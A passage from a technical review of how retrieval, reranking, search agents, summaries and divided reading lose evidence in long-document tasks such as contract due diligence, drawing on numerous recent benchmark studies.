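When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 profiles. The test therefore doesn't show that the models failed because they had too few dimensions, and the researchers conclude that the models must have other weaknesses.

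Two later papers look for a cause other than the number of dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that embeddings can achieve nearly the best possible separation with a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. That number also grows roughly in proportion to *k*, so large answer sets still need many dimensions. The best possible *γ* shrinks as *k* grows, to about 1/(2√*k*). For *k* = 100, it is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions could provide the 0.1 assumed above.

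Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested how much of the loss comes from how models turn questions into vectors. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best possible vector for each question. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the correct documents. The models' own vectors rarely retrieved more than half and often retrieved less than a quarter. Further training on example questions helped very little with new ones. On BRIGHT, a set of hard questions that often share few words with their answers, a trained Qwen3 model retrieved 98.2 percent of the correct documents for the training questions but only 24.5 percent for new ones.

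This makes the embedding of the question the likelier weak point in most searches, although a method given the answers will naturally look good. The main exception, which matters to anyone who has to find every instance, was a collection of COVID-19 research papers. Half the questions there had 529 or more relevant documents, and even the best vectors did noticeably worse.

### Judging the question and the segment together

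An embedding model has to summarise each segment before anyone asks a question. A reranker, also called a cross-encoder, instead takes the question and one segment as a single input, compares their words directly and produces a relevance score. It can detect that the consent in the logo clause concerns only a logo. A good reranker would probably put the assignment clause first and the definition second, and give the amendment a low score because the question doesn't mention dates.

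Rerankers take a lot of computation because the software can't work out their scores in advance. With 100,000 segments, every new question requires 100,000 runs of the model, so reviewers normally use rerankers only on a short list from a less intensive search.

A general language model can do the same job with written instructions. The reviewer might ask it to rate each segment from 0 to 3 by how much the segment could affect whether the purchase needs consent, and add that definitions count, as does anything that affects whether the contract is still in force. This instruction makes the model more likely to keep the amendment, but it depends on the reviewer knowing that an expired contract would change the answer. A four-point scale also produces many ties, so the reviewer can't easily ask for just a few more segments.

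The model can also compare several segments in one call. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles from the small LIMIT test and all 1,000 questions, and it answered every question correctly. But that input was short, and models become less reliable when a long input contains many similar passages.

In a sweep, a model checks every segment for one stated kind of evidence. Sweeping 100,000 segments of 150 tokens each means processing 15 million tokens per question, plus the instructions sent with each call.

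### Where to draw the line

These scores only rank the segments. Someone still has to decide where to stop reading, either after a fixed number of segments or at a minimum score.

Selecting a fixed number of segments makes the reading load predictable, but the number doesn't depend on how many segments are relevant. If forty clauses require consent and the reader receives twenty segments, selection recall cannot exceed 50 percent, however good the ranking is. If no clause requires consent, the reader still receives twenty segments.

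Selecting every segment that reaches a minimum score lets the number of segments vary with the question, but the right minimum is hard to set. BM25 adds up a contribution from each search term, so longer queries tend to produce higher scores, and the term weights change as the archive grows. Cosine similarities from different embedding models are not comparable. A minimum that works for consent clauses may be far too strict for liability caps, so a reviewer needs some segments with known answers for each kind of question.

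Under either rule, the last gains in selection recall usually require the most extra reading. On the small LIMIT test, Promptriever's top 2 results contained 54.3 percent of the correct profiles, its top 10 contained 90.0 percent, and its top 20 contained 97.7 percent. Going from 10 to 20 profiles doubled the reading but raised recall by only 7.7 percentage points, and 20 profiles are 43 percent of the collection. In the contract example, a minimum cosine of 0.5 keeps the assignment clause and the definition. No minimum can keep the amendment without also keeping the logo and staffing clauses, because the amendment ranks last.

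### Cascades

Large reviews usually combine methods in a cascade, using filters that need little computation to reduce the text before running more demanding ones. BM25 might reduce 100,000 segments to 1,000, a reranker might reduce those to 100, and a language model might choose 20 for the reader. In this example, the language model processes about 15,000 tokens instead of 15 million.

The saving depends on each stage processing only what the previous one kept, so later stages cannot recover a segment that an early filter drops. Suppose the contract reviewer uses BM25 to keep three segments and then runs a reranker. BM25 drops the definition by a margin of 0.02 points, so the reranker, which would have ranked it second, receives only the assignment, logo and staffing clauses. The reranker correctly puts the assignment clause first, and the resulting list looks sensible even though the definition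 is missing.

The recalls of successive stages multiply, so if the first filter keeps 90 percent of the relevant segments, the whole cascade can find at most 90 percent of them. Relaxing that filter is usually better than perfecting a later stage, because a few thousand more segments add little computation if the next stage also needs fairly little for each one.

Another remedy is to run two different filters and keep whatever either one finds. If one finds 80 percent of the relevant segments and the other 70 percent, and their misses are independent, together they find 94 percent. If the second filter instead searched only what the first one kept, they would find just 56 percent. In practice the gain from combining them is smaller, because both filters tend to miss the difficult segments. In the contract example, the top three from BM25 and the top three from the embedding search together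 cover every segment except the amendment.

*CourtNav* (Khadloya, Juvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for judges in India, who have to find passages in long case files during hearings. The system runs BM25 alongside a multi-vector search, merges the results, removes duplicates and can then rerank a short list. The researchers tested it on 15 documents averaging 100 pages, with 600 questions written by lawyers. Keyword search did well on statutes and names, while embedding search handled paraphrases better but missed exact citations. The combination of BM25 and multi-vector search was the most accurate. Lawyers took an average of about 200 seconds to reach the right passage with an ordinary PDF reader and 6 seconds with CourtNav. But every question had a known passage to find, so the test didn't measure how often the system would find all the relevant passages, or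 how it behaves when there are none.

### Agents that search, read and search again

An agent is a model that can use tools over several steps. It can search, read a small window of text around a match, and use what it learns to choose the next search. In the contract example, it might search for "consent" and read the assignment clause. To find out what counts as an assignment, it would then search for "assignment" and find the definition. To check whether the contract will still be in force, it would search for "expiry" and find the amendment. Searching this way can find segments that no single query would rank highly.

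The agent also decides when to stop, which is a weakness. If it stopped after reading the assignment clause, it might conclude that a sale of the company is not an assignment and so needs no consent. That answer would be wrong even though it quoted a genuine clause.

Belcak and colleagues, whose comparison of context windows appeared earlier, built a simple agent of this kind. They store each long document as a text file instead of putting it in the prompt. The agent can list the files, check their sizes and search them for patterns. The doc-syn command suggests variants of a search term, which helps when the document uses a different word. The doc-read command displays 6,000 characters by default and at most 8,000, along with directions for opening the next stretch of text. Belcak and colleagues instruct the agent to "read only what you need".

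In one recorded run, the agent had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, using a grammar about one million characters long. It searched for a word from the sentence, opened 36 lines around a match and then read more of the surrounding grammar. In another run, the agent had to rank industries by consumer-related infringements, excluding broadcasting. It searched four documents totalling about 404,000 characters for several related phrases, then read a 28-line passage with the counts it needed. The search program scanned whole files in these runs, but the model read only the matches and the passages it opened. Accuracy was generally at least as high as when the model was given the whole input, but these tests had definite answers, and an instruction to read as little as possible would work much less well for finding every consent clause.

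An agent opens text in separate windows, so software can record exactly which parts the agent has seen. Gavel-Agent, presented in *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), uses such a record. It extracts 26 kinds of information, such as filing dates and remedies sought, from the documents of civil rights lawsuits. The agent reads up to 10,000 tokens at a time by specifying the first and last token. It can also search for a pattern, which returns matches with 100 to 1,000 tokens of context. It must support every extracted value with a verbatim quotation and its location.

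After each action, the software builds a new prompt with a catalogue of the documents, which shows the areas the agent has explored, and a list of up to 100 past actions. The five most recent actions include the full text the agent received, while older ones are shortened to notes such as "read 3,000 tokens". This lets the agent avoid repeating its work without carrying everything it has read into each step.

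A human reviewer can use the same kind of record to find the discard set. Suppose an agent has read tokens 0–6,000, 5,000–9,000 and 22,000–30,000 of a 40,000-token contract. The first two ranges overlap, so it has seen 17,000 different tokens, or 42.5 percent of the contract. The discard set is 9,000–22,000 and 30,000–40,000. If the agent reports that the contract has no exclusivity clause, the reviewer can check those two ranges for one. The record should include text displayed around search matches, but not text that a search scanned without displaying. It doesn't show whether the model noticed everything in the passages it opened.

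Unread pages are a particular concern when the agent works from a fixed list. Dou and colleagues found that 78 percent of expert-written case summaries contained facts outside the 26 categories, with an average of 6.8 such facts. An agent that searches only for listed items has no reason to open a page where the only relevant facts are unlisted.

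## Which evidence is most likely to be discarded?

Selection tends to keep segments that look relevant on their own. But lawyers often write a rule in one part of a contract and change it in another, and the change can look like routine drafting to anyone who hasn't read the rule. A filter that judges each segment separately may therefore keep the rule and discard the change.

### A liability cap in three places

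Suppose that the company for sale supplies booking software to a chain of 30 clinics. The buyer wants to know how much the company could owe if the software fails. Three passages in the contract affect the answer:

| Place | Text |
|---|---|
| Clause 14 | Liability cap. The Supplier's liability for any one Incident shall not exceed £2 million. |
| Clause 1 | "Incident" means a failure at a single clinic. |
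| Schedule 5 | Clause 14 does not apply to the loss of patient records. |

A reader who sees only clause 14 will report a limit of £2 million. Under clause 1, a failure at all 30 clinics counts as 30 incidents, so the limit for that failure is £60 million. Under Schedule 5, there is no limit if the failure destroys patient records.

A keyword search for "liability cap" returns clause 14 but misses the definition and the schedule, which contain neither word and so score zero under BM25. An embedding search may not do much better, because the definition is about clinics and the schedule is about medical records, and the contract probably has dozens of other passages on those subjects. A clause about the Supplier's insurance could easily rank above both. Even a reranker can't resolve the schedule's reference to "clause 14" unless the software also supplies that clause.

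Finding part of the evidence can be worse than finding none. If the search missed all three passages, the reader would report that the contract has no cap, and a lawyer who expected one would probably look again. If it found only clause 14, the reader would report a precise figure supported by a real quotation, so nobody would have an obvious reason to check.

A careful reader could still find the other two passages. The capital letter in "Incident" suggests a defined term, and a search for "clause 14" would find the schedule. But a system that selects passages only once can't use these clues to search again. The search for "clause 14" would also fail if the schedule began "No limit in this agreement applies to" and left out the clause number.

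### How contract-review tests treat such clauses

Hendrycks and colleagues' *CUAD* has separate questions about capped and uncapped liability. The uncapped liability question includes contracts that leave only one type of breach uncapped, as Schedule 5 does. Another question covers exceptions to non-compete and exclusivity clauses. But none of the 41 questions covers definitions that change how another clause applies, so a model could probably score well on liability without finding clause 1.

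Two other datasets test related skills. *ContractNLI* (2021) requires a model to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement, and to find the evidence. As *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) points out, *ContractNLI* noted that exceptions and negation make this difficult. *LegalBench-RAG* (2024) tests the search step separately by comparing the text a search returns with the passages that answer each question.

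*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on whole contracts from *CUAD*'s test set, which contains 102 contracts and 4,128 contract-question pairs. The models had to quote the sentences that answered each question or reply "no related clause", which was the correct reply for about 70 percent of the pairs. The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an F1 score of 0.644, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported clauses that are correct). The paper also reports F2, which gives recall more weight, and the two scores together imply that GPT-4.1 mini had a recall of about 70 percent and a precision of about 59 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same recall, but its precision was only about 38 percent.

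An answer counted as correct only if it included all the text the experts had marked. GPT-4.1 mini missed about 30 percent of the answers, but it wrongly replied "no related clause" to about 7 percent of the questions that had an answer. Most of its misses must therefore have been answers that contained either the wrong text or only part of the right text. A partial quotation is often harmless, but it can be as misleading as clause 14 if the missing words are "except as stated in Schedule 5".

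Scores also vary widely between types of clause, which is not visible in the averages. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on governing law, which most contracts state in similar words, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. Gemma 3 12B, the other model that Liu and colleagues examined by category, also scored close to zero on those three. Some of these clauses are rare, so a few strict markings could lower a score considerably. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones should do better. But a buyer who relied on a good average would not have known that the model almost never found uncapped liability clauses in full.

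The models had the whole contract, so these were reading failures. But if a system used one of these models to choose clauses for a lawyer, the lawyer would never see the clauses the model failed to recognise.

### Different words and distant passages

Evidence in unfamiliar wording is the easiest kind to anticipate. A contract may call a liability cap a "ceiling on damages" or a "maximum aggregate amount", and a keyword search will miss it unless the reviewer thought of those phrases. In the synonym test by Weller and colleagues, such rewording hurt BM25 far more than it hurt the embedding model Qwen3. A list of synonyms would help here, but not with Schedule 5, which doesn't describe a liability cap at all and matters only because of the clause it refers to.

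Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, show how often a passage on a web page depends on text elsewhere. Their system collects claims about which hospitals use which software, and keeps a claim only if a quotation from the page supports it. But a quotation often leaves out one of the names. For example, a testimonial may say that "we" need more licences, while the hospital's name appears only in the page title. When a quotation doesn't name both the hospital and the product, a model therefore reads the whole page. On 266 pages from software vendors' websites, this step raised recall from 36 to 81 percent and precision from 89 to 93 percent. Each version was run only once, but a difference in recall that large is unlikely to be chance.

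The system's final check partly undoes this gain. A panel of five model calls votes on each claim, but it receives only the section around the quotation, up to 6,000 characters, along with any supporting sentence and argument from the whole-page reader. In the main test, the panel rejected 594 claims that the whole-page reader had already confirmed, and 391 of those were correct. Duran and colleagues report that the evidence for most of the 391 was outside the panel's excerpt, though they give no exact share. The missing evidence might be a "Trusted by" heading above a row of customers' logos, or the name under a testimonial.

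The panel was right to reject the other 203 claims. If the system had accepted every claim that the whole-page reader confirmed, its recall would have risen from 71 to 79 percent and its precision would have fallen from 94 to 90 percent. The panel's stricter rule may be the better choice for a catalogue of hospital software, where a wrongly listed customer can mislead buyers. A lawyer looking for unlimited-liability clauses would probably prefer the higher recall. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because two models produced the answer key and people checked only part of it.

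Evidence of contradictions between distant sections of a document is especially likely to be discarded. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 such contradictions in four documents. In a software agreement, for example, one section caps an indemnity at 200 percent and another leaves data breaches uncapped. Neither section is wrong by itself, and the conflict is nearly the same as the one between clause 14 and Schedule 5.

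Claude Opus 4.7 found 87.5 percent of the contradictions in two of the documents when it could see the whole document. Fukui then divided the sections among five copies of the model and combined their reviews into one report, which included only 15.0 percent of the contradictions. Every section went to at least one copy, but Fukui deliberately sent the two halves of each contradiction to different copies. A reader is in much the same position when a filter keeps clause 14 but drops Schedule 5.

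Because the test deliberately separated the halves, 15 percent is probably closer to a worst case than to a typical result. The experiment was also small, and a model judged the reports. However, the drop was similar in a larger run with ten model configurations. Nine of them found most of the contradictions in whole documents, and each lost about two-thirds or more of its detections when the documents were divided.

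*ContraVis*, the tool that links paragraphs by their cross-references and meaning, is designed to keep such halves together. In a controlled comparison, following the links recovered more planted contradictions as contracts grew, but also produced more candidates for a lawyer to check. In the booking contract, a link from the schedule's mention of "clause 14" back to that clause would be enough to retrieve the exception.

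### Evidence spread over ordinary passages

Selection can discard evidence that matters only when several passages are read together. Suppose a company being acquired has twelve distribution contracts, each giving one distributor sole rights in one region. One such contract is unremarkable, but together they could leave the buyer with almost nowhere to sell. A selection step that looks for unusual clauses is unlikely to keep any of them.

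Small differences in selection recall can greatly affect whether a reader notices the pattern. Suppose a reader will notice it after seeing any eight of the twelve clauses, and selection keeps or drops each clause independently. If each clause has a 30 percent chance of being kept, the reader has about a 1 percent chance of seeing enough of them. If each has a 60 percent chance, that rises to about 44 percent. In practice the twelve clauses would probably have similar wording, so a filter would tend to keep or drop them together. Whether the reader saw the pattern would then depend largely on whether the reviewer had thought to ask about regional rights.

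Patterns noticed during a review may never reach the final report. In one of Fukui's divided reviews, a copy of Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its private record that "every asymmetry tilts the same way". Another copy noted that the cap, the warranty and the ownership terms all favoured the same party. But the final report mentioned none of the four contradictions planted in that contract. Fukui chose this single run as an illustration, so it can't show how often such observations get lost.

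### Missing items

If a contract has no liability cap, a ranked search for one will still return something, perhaps the insurance clause or a limit on late fees. The reader then has to decide whether the cap is absent or the search failed.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of defects in contracts, includes omissions alongside inconsistent terms and broken cross-references. One of its examples is a construction contract that lacked a waiver of consequential damages or a clear limit on liability. An experienced construction lawyer would expect such terms, but a selection step has to be given that information, for example in a checklist of clauses that this type of contract should contain.

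Even when models are given the full text, they are unreliable at reporting that something is missing. Fu and colleagues' test with deleted lines, described earlier, showed this for omissions that a model could find by comparing two versions. *ContractEval* is closer to a lawyer's work because many of its questions have no answer in the contract. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 mini reported a clause for about a fifth of these questions.

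The models also made the opposite mistake, replying "no related clause" to questions that had an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 1.1 percent of those questions, and a compressed version of Qwen3 8B did it for 30.6 percent. Gemma 3 4B never did, which Liu and colleagues call an impressive result. But its low F1 and F2 scores imply that it reported a clause for more than four-fifths of the questions that had no answer, so it avoided the mistake largely because it rarely replied "no related clause" at all. A reviewer who wants to rely on a "not found" answer therefore needs to know both error rates.

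### Problems that no query anticipated

Several experts usually review the same scientific paper, so comparing their reviews gives some idea of how many problems a single reviewer overlooks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and they could open the manuscript, supplements and code.

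On average, only 25.8 percent of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review of the same paper. A single AI reviewer matched 27.1 percent, and the three AI reviewers together matched 46.3 percent. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review, and experts judged roughly four-fifths of those correct. So when one person writes all the queries for a contract review, they will probably miss many problems that an equally competent colleague would have raised.

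The comparison is limited evidence about selection because all the reviewers had access to the full paper. The AI reviewers could also make at most five criticisms each, while the human reviews contained 8.8 on average. Some criticisms are matters of taste, and missing one of those does less harm than missing an uncapped liability.

The three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper as a human for 83.0 percent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism for only 46.3 percent. If contracts are similar, it may be easier to predict where a problem lies than what it is. This result is encouraging for selection, because a selection step only has to deliver the right passage, and a lawyer can then notice something that the query didn't mention. This only works if the selection criteria are broad. A request for "clauses that could cost the company money" makes such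 discoveries more likely than a search for "liability cap".

### What summaries leave out

Instead of choosing among documents, some systems use a model to summarise each one. The reviewer or another model then works from the summaries. Every document is represented, but the summariser drops some details, often before anyone has asked a question.

*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,251 legal assignments created by the legal AI company Harvey. A typical assignment has seven source documents and 57 marking criteria. GPT-5.5 met 79.8 percent of all the criteria but completed only 47 assignments without a failure. About 40 percent of its failures were missing facts or errors with numbers and dates.

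Some of the missing facts came from documents the agent had read. In one review of loan terms, it opened all seven documents but left out the formula for earnings and the caps of 15 percent and $7.5 million. In other cases, the agent cited spreadsheets it had never opened. The program that sorted the 15,171 failures classified only 18 as failures to reconcile documents. But it assigned each failure to the first category that matched and checked for numbers and dates first, so it could have counted a missed connection between two amounts as a number error.

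Geng and Liu show that the smaller GPT-5.4-mini agent became less accurate as the total length of the source documents grew. They then gave this agent a stored summary of each document, about a quarter as long as the original. The summaries listed names, important terms, amounts and dates, with line numbers so that the agent could find the full passages. The average change in accuracy was close to zero and slightly negative. It didn't improve as the documents grew longer, although the summaries should have helped most on the longest assignments if length was the problem.

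Geng and Liu think the agent treated the summaries as a shorter version of the evidence when it should have used them as an index to the originals. Consistent with this, the largest losses came in tasks that depend on individual facts, such as extracting terms or comparing documents. They conclude that an agent needs procedures that make it return to the sources and check its work.

Their full framework, Parthenon, includes such procedures. It requires checks of amounts, dates and citations, and gives detailed instructions for each type of assignment. With it, GPT-5.4-mini met 82.0 percent of the criteria, up from 68.2. Parthenon can also produce document summaries, so an agent can use summaries and still do well when it has other reasons to open the originals. But the framework changes many things at once, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from going back to the sources.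 The link between length and accuracy is also only a correlation, since assignments with more documents may be harder in other ways. Both researchers give addresses at a company, tapntell.ai, so an independent test would be useful.

Almost any summary of the booking contract would keep "Liability capped at £2 million per incident", because it contains an amount and an important legal term. But a reasonable summary could leave out the exception in Schedule 5, which has no amount or date and may look like a detail about medical records. The cap would then seem more certain than it is, and a reader would have no reason to open the schedule.

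Agents can also lose evidence after reading it. When an agent's context window fills up, the software may replace earlier text with a summary written by the model, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a passage, the agent must reopen the file to use it.

Kim and colleagues attribute a common fault in the AI reviews of scientific papers to compaction. In 37 comments, experts pointed out that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction over eight lines and gave the equation.

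The explanation is plausible, because some papers came with thousands of code files, far more than an agent could keep in its context window. But Kim and colleagues don't report a comparison of reviews with and without compaction, and the average manuscript, at 8,820 words or roughly 12,000 tokens, would fill only about 6 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's context window. The agent may instead never have opened the relevant lines, or it may have read them and missed their importance. The 37 comments also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because experts could choose whether to explain their ratings. Whatever the cause, an agent can avoid many of these errors by searching the original files again before it reports that something is missing.

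## Is it more accurate to read selected parts, the whole input, or every part separately?

The most accurate method depends mostly on how much of the input a question needs. When a few passages are enough to answer it, a model that reads only selected parts is usually about as accurate as one that reads everything, and often more accurate. When nearly every passage matters, selection leaves out too much, and models tend to do best if they read every part separately and combine the findings. But reading parts separately can miss evidence that is split between distant passages.

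### How many segments to keep

Keeping more segments raises selection recall, *s*, because fewer relevant ones are discarded. It also gives the reader more text, which can lower reading recall, *r*. The chance of catching a relevant segment is *s* × *r*, so it may be highest between a short selection and the whole input.

The table shows this calculation for an archive of 1,000 segments and two readers, one of which handles long inputs much better than the other. All values are invented.

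| Segments kept | *s* | *r*, weaker reader | *s* × *r*, weaker | *r*, stronger reader | *s* × *r*, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The weaker reader does best with 200 segments. Going from 200 to 500 raises selection recall by about 5 percent but cuts this reader's recall by about 11 percent, so the product of the two falls. The stronger reader loses so little recall on longer inputs that it should read everything. The best number of segments also depends on the question. If an answer requires three segments, and selection keeps or drops each one independently, the weaker reader's chance of answering correctly is *s*³ × *r*, where *s* is selection recall and *r* is the reader's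 recall. This chance is 0.71 with 200 segments and 0.73 with 500, so the weaker reader does better with a larger selection on such questions.

Several studies found that real systems answer more accurately as they receive more passages, up to a point, and then do worse. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) reports this pattern in four models. *LongRAG* (2024) reports that a search returning 200 short passages reached a recall of 91 percent, but the final answers became less accurate. Both studies attribute the decline to "hard negatives", passages that resemble the right one without answering the question. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* also found that hard negatives from better search methods did more harm than those from weaker ones, so improving the search can make it harder for the model to answer correctly.

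*LongBench v2* (2024) compared selected passages with the full input by splitting each text into 512-token chunks and giving models between 4 and 256 of the chunks most similar to the question. Qwen2.5 and GLM-4-Plus stopped improving at about 32,000 tokens, and both did better with that selection than with their full 128,000-token window. GPT-4o seemed to handle long inputs better. It kept improving up to the largest selection, and even with that one it scored 0.6 points lower than without selection. Models have become much better at long inputs since then, so the best selection size has probably grown for most of them.

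Besides hard negatives, input length can reduce reading recall. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models perform worse on longer inputs even when they can retrieve the evidence perfectly.

A selection that is large enough for a short text can be far too small for a long one. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measured how many chunks a search must return to cover the evidence for every question in a test. The texts had 66 chunks at 10,000 tokens and 5,730 at a million, so ten chunks are 15 percent of the shorter text and 0.2 percent of the longer one. The number of chunks required stayed manageable for questions that needed one fact, but for questions that needed two linked facts, the search had to return a large fraction of the million-token text. This standard is strict because the number depends on the hardest question,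 but a reviewer who has to find everything faces a similar one.

Selecting passages can still be more accurate than reading the whole input. *UNREAL* (2026), which presents a new selection method, found that accuracy dropped sharply as inputs grew when models read them whole, but stayed much steadier when models read selected chunks. The models it tested include fairly small open ones, such as Qwen3.5-35B, which are more likely to resemble the weaker reader.

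### Selective reading against the whole input

Belcak and colleagues used stronger models to compare their agent, described earlier, with the same models given the whole input. The agent searches text files and opens short passages, and it uses compaction if its conversation gets too long. Its context was limited to 16,000 tokens, or 48,000 in the needle test. The table shows scores in percent, first for the whole input and then for selective reading.

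| Benchmark | Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Answer multiple-choice questions on documents and code | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 |
| LOONG | Combine evidence from several complete documents | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reason across sets of real documents | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | Find one planted sentence | 60.0 → 100.0 | 80.0 → 100.0 |
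| RULER | Look up, trace and count items | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | Find all 32 marked numbers | 65.1 → 81.2 | 76.6 → 81.2 |
| BABILong | Combine facts scattered through book text | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 |

The changes range from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Counting-Stars row counts only completely correct answers, but by average score both models were already above 98 with the whole input. Selective reading also saved money. At standard prices, the LOONG questions cost $1,368 when Opus read everything and $502 with the agent.

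The largest gains are probably partly due to how the baseline ran. Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, but the RULER texts were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, so it can't have received any of them whole in a single call. Belcak and colleagues write that the baseline received the entire input, but they don't explain what happened when it didn't fit. The software may have cut the text or counted a failed call as a wrong answer.

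The needle scores are suspiciously round. Opus scored 60.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 80.0 percent, which is exactly 75 and 100 correct answers out of 125. If the questions were spread evenly over five lengths, Opus would get its score by missing every question at the two greatest lengths and no others, and GPT-5.6 Sol would get its score by missing only those at the greatest length. This is only a guess, but GPT-5.6 Sol's window of about a million tokens should easily hold the longest text, and Yen and colleagues found its lookup nearly perfect at 512,000 tokens. A lower limit in the test software would explain the difference.

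The same doubt applies to BABILong. Its 550 questions come with texts of five lengths, from 64,000 to one million tokens. If the questions were spread evenly, reading every text in full would take at least 138 million tokens, but the baselines' reported totals are about 70 million. However, some of the reported totals may be estimates, since LOONG's is 272.0 million for both models and different models usually divide text into tokens differently.

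The agent also had more opportunity to work on its answers. On LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 60 tokens per question when it received the whole input and about 8,600 when it read selectively. Part of its improvement may come from this extra work rather than the shorter context.

On LongBench v2, the baseline doesn't seem to have read the whole input. GPT-5.6 Sol took in an average of only 18,000 new tokens per question, although the documents are up to two million words long. Both models' records also contain a lot of text carried over from earlier calls, which suggests the baseline worked in several steps. The nearly equal scores on this benchmark may therefore come from two forms of selective reading.

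Counting-Stars is the fairest of the seven comparisons because its texts, at most 128,000 tokens long, fit in both models' context windows, and the agents wrote less than the baselines did. The agents' share of perfect answers was still higher, by 16.1 points for Opus and 4.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So selective reading seems to help on some tasks, but the gains of 20 to 40 points elsewhere are doubtful estimates of its effect.

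Belcak and colleagues say their evidence doesn't rule out tasks where a long context helps, or prove that a short one is always enough. They also say that compaction loses information. In their example, an agent watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report one result, but a summary of fixed size must eventually omit some tosses. They propose keeping the full record in a file that the agent can search, which would work if the toss's number is known. They attribute the perfect needle scores partly to words that the questions share with the planted sentences.

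### When the question doesn't say what to look for

All seven benchmarks specify what to find, and the text contains the answer. The agent's instructions rely on this, because they direct it to search for the names and claims that each possible answer depends on. A lawyer who asks which country's law governs a contract also specifies what to find, but one who asks whether anything in the file could hurt the buyer doesn't, and the right answer might be no. The benchmarks don't measure how often an agent would invent a problem in a file that has none, or stop searching before it reached a real one.

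Counting-Stars requires finding every number, but each one carries the same kind of marker, so a single search can return them all. Forty consent clauses written by different lawyers have no shared marker to search for.

The agents in these experiments read roughly the same amount however long the documents were. That is efficient if one passage contains the answer. But an archive of 500 contracts probably has about ten times as many consent clauses as an archive of 50, and an agent that reads the same amount in both will find a much smaller share of them.

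In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions need information from hundreds of documents at a time. Four systems that searched passages, graphs or summaries answered 9 to 12 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers' own system, R3Con, uses a fixed procedure to go through every document and answered 70.6 percent correctly with the same small open model, Qwen3.5-35B. Claude Code, a coding agent that received the documents in a folder, reached 70 percent without a fixed procedure, but it used the larger Claude Sonnet 5 and cost 3.7 times as much.

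The same study tested a search agent called A-RAG on Loong (LOONG in the table). It answered 35.0 percent of the questions that involved locating a fact, but only 2.7 percent of those that involved sorting evidence from many documents into groups. Belcak and colleagues' agents did far better on Loong overall, so much of the failure must come from A-RAG's weaker model or its search tools. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of question shows that a search that works for finding one fact can be nearly useless for finding a pattern across a whole archive.

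### Reading every part separately

In a sweep, the software asks the same question about each segment in a separate call, then merges the answers. No segment is left out, so selection recall is 1, and each call is short enough for reading recall to stay high. For the consent question, the software might give each call one contract and ask for any clause that restricts a sale.

Cutting by length instead can break a clause in two. A common remedy is to repeat the end of one piece at the start of the next. If software cuts 100,000 tokens into pieces of 10,000 with an overlap of 1,000, it produces 11 pieces and the model reads 110,000 tokens. The overlap keeps a sentence on a boundary whole, but it doesn't put clause 1 in the same piece as a schedule 40 pages later.

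The merging step has to suit the question. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its own piece, the merged answer will often be wrong, because the two smallest numbers overall may be in different pieces. Each call should instead return the two smallest numbers in its piece.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, use this example and separate the possible losses with a formula:

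share of the ideal score kept = *task* × *merging* × *reading*

*Task* is the share that would be kept if every call and the merging step were as good as possible. It is low when the answer depends on connections between pieces. *Merging* is the share kept when a real model combines perfect partial answers, and *reading* is the share kept when real partial answers replace the perfect ones. Better models can raise *merging* and *reading*, but they can't recover a connection that was lost when the input was split.

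The researchers split inputs of 128,000 tokens into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference to simple lookup, but it helped with finding numbers, summarizing, and answering questions about long texts. Splitting failed when the model had to identify a masked speaker in a script, because the clues were spread throughout the dialogue. Overlapping the pieces by 1,000 tokens had mixed and mostly small effects.

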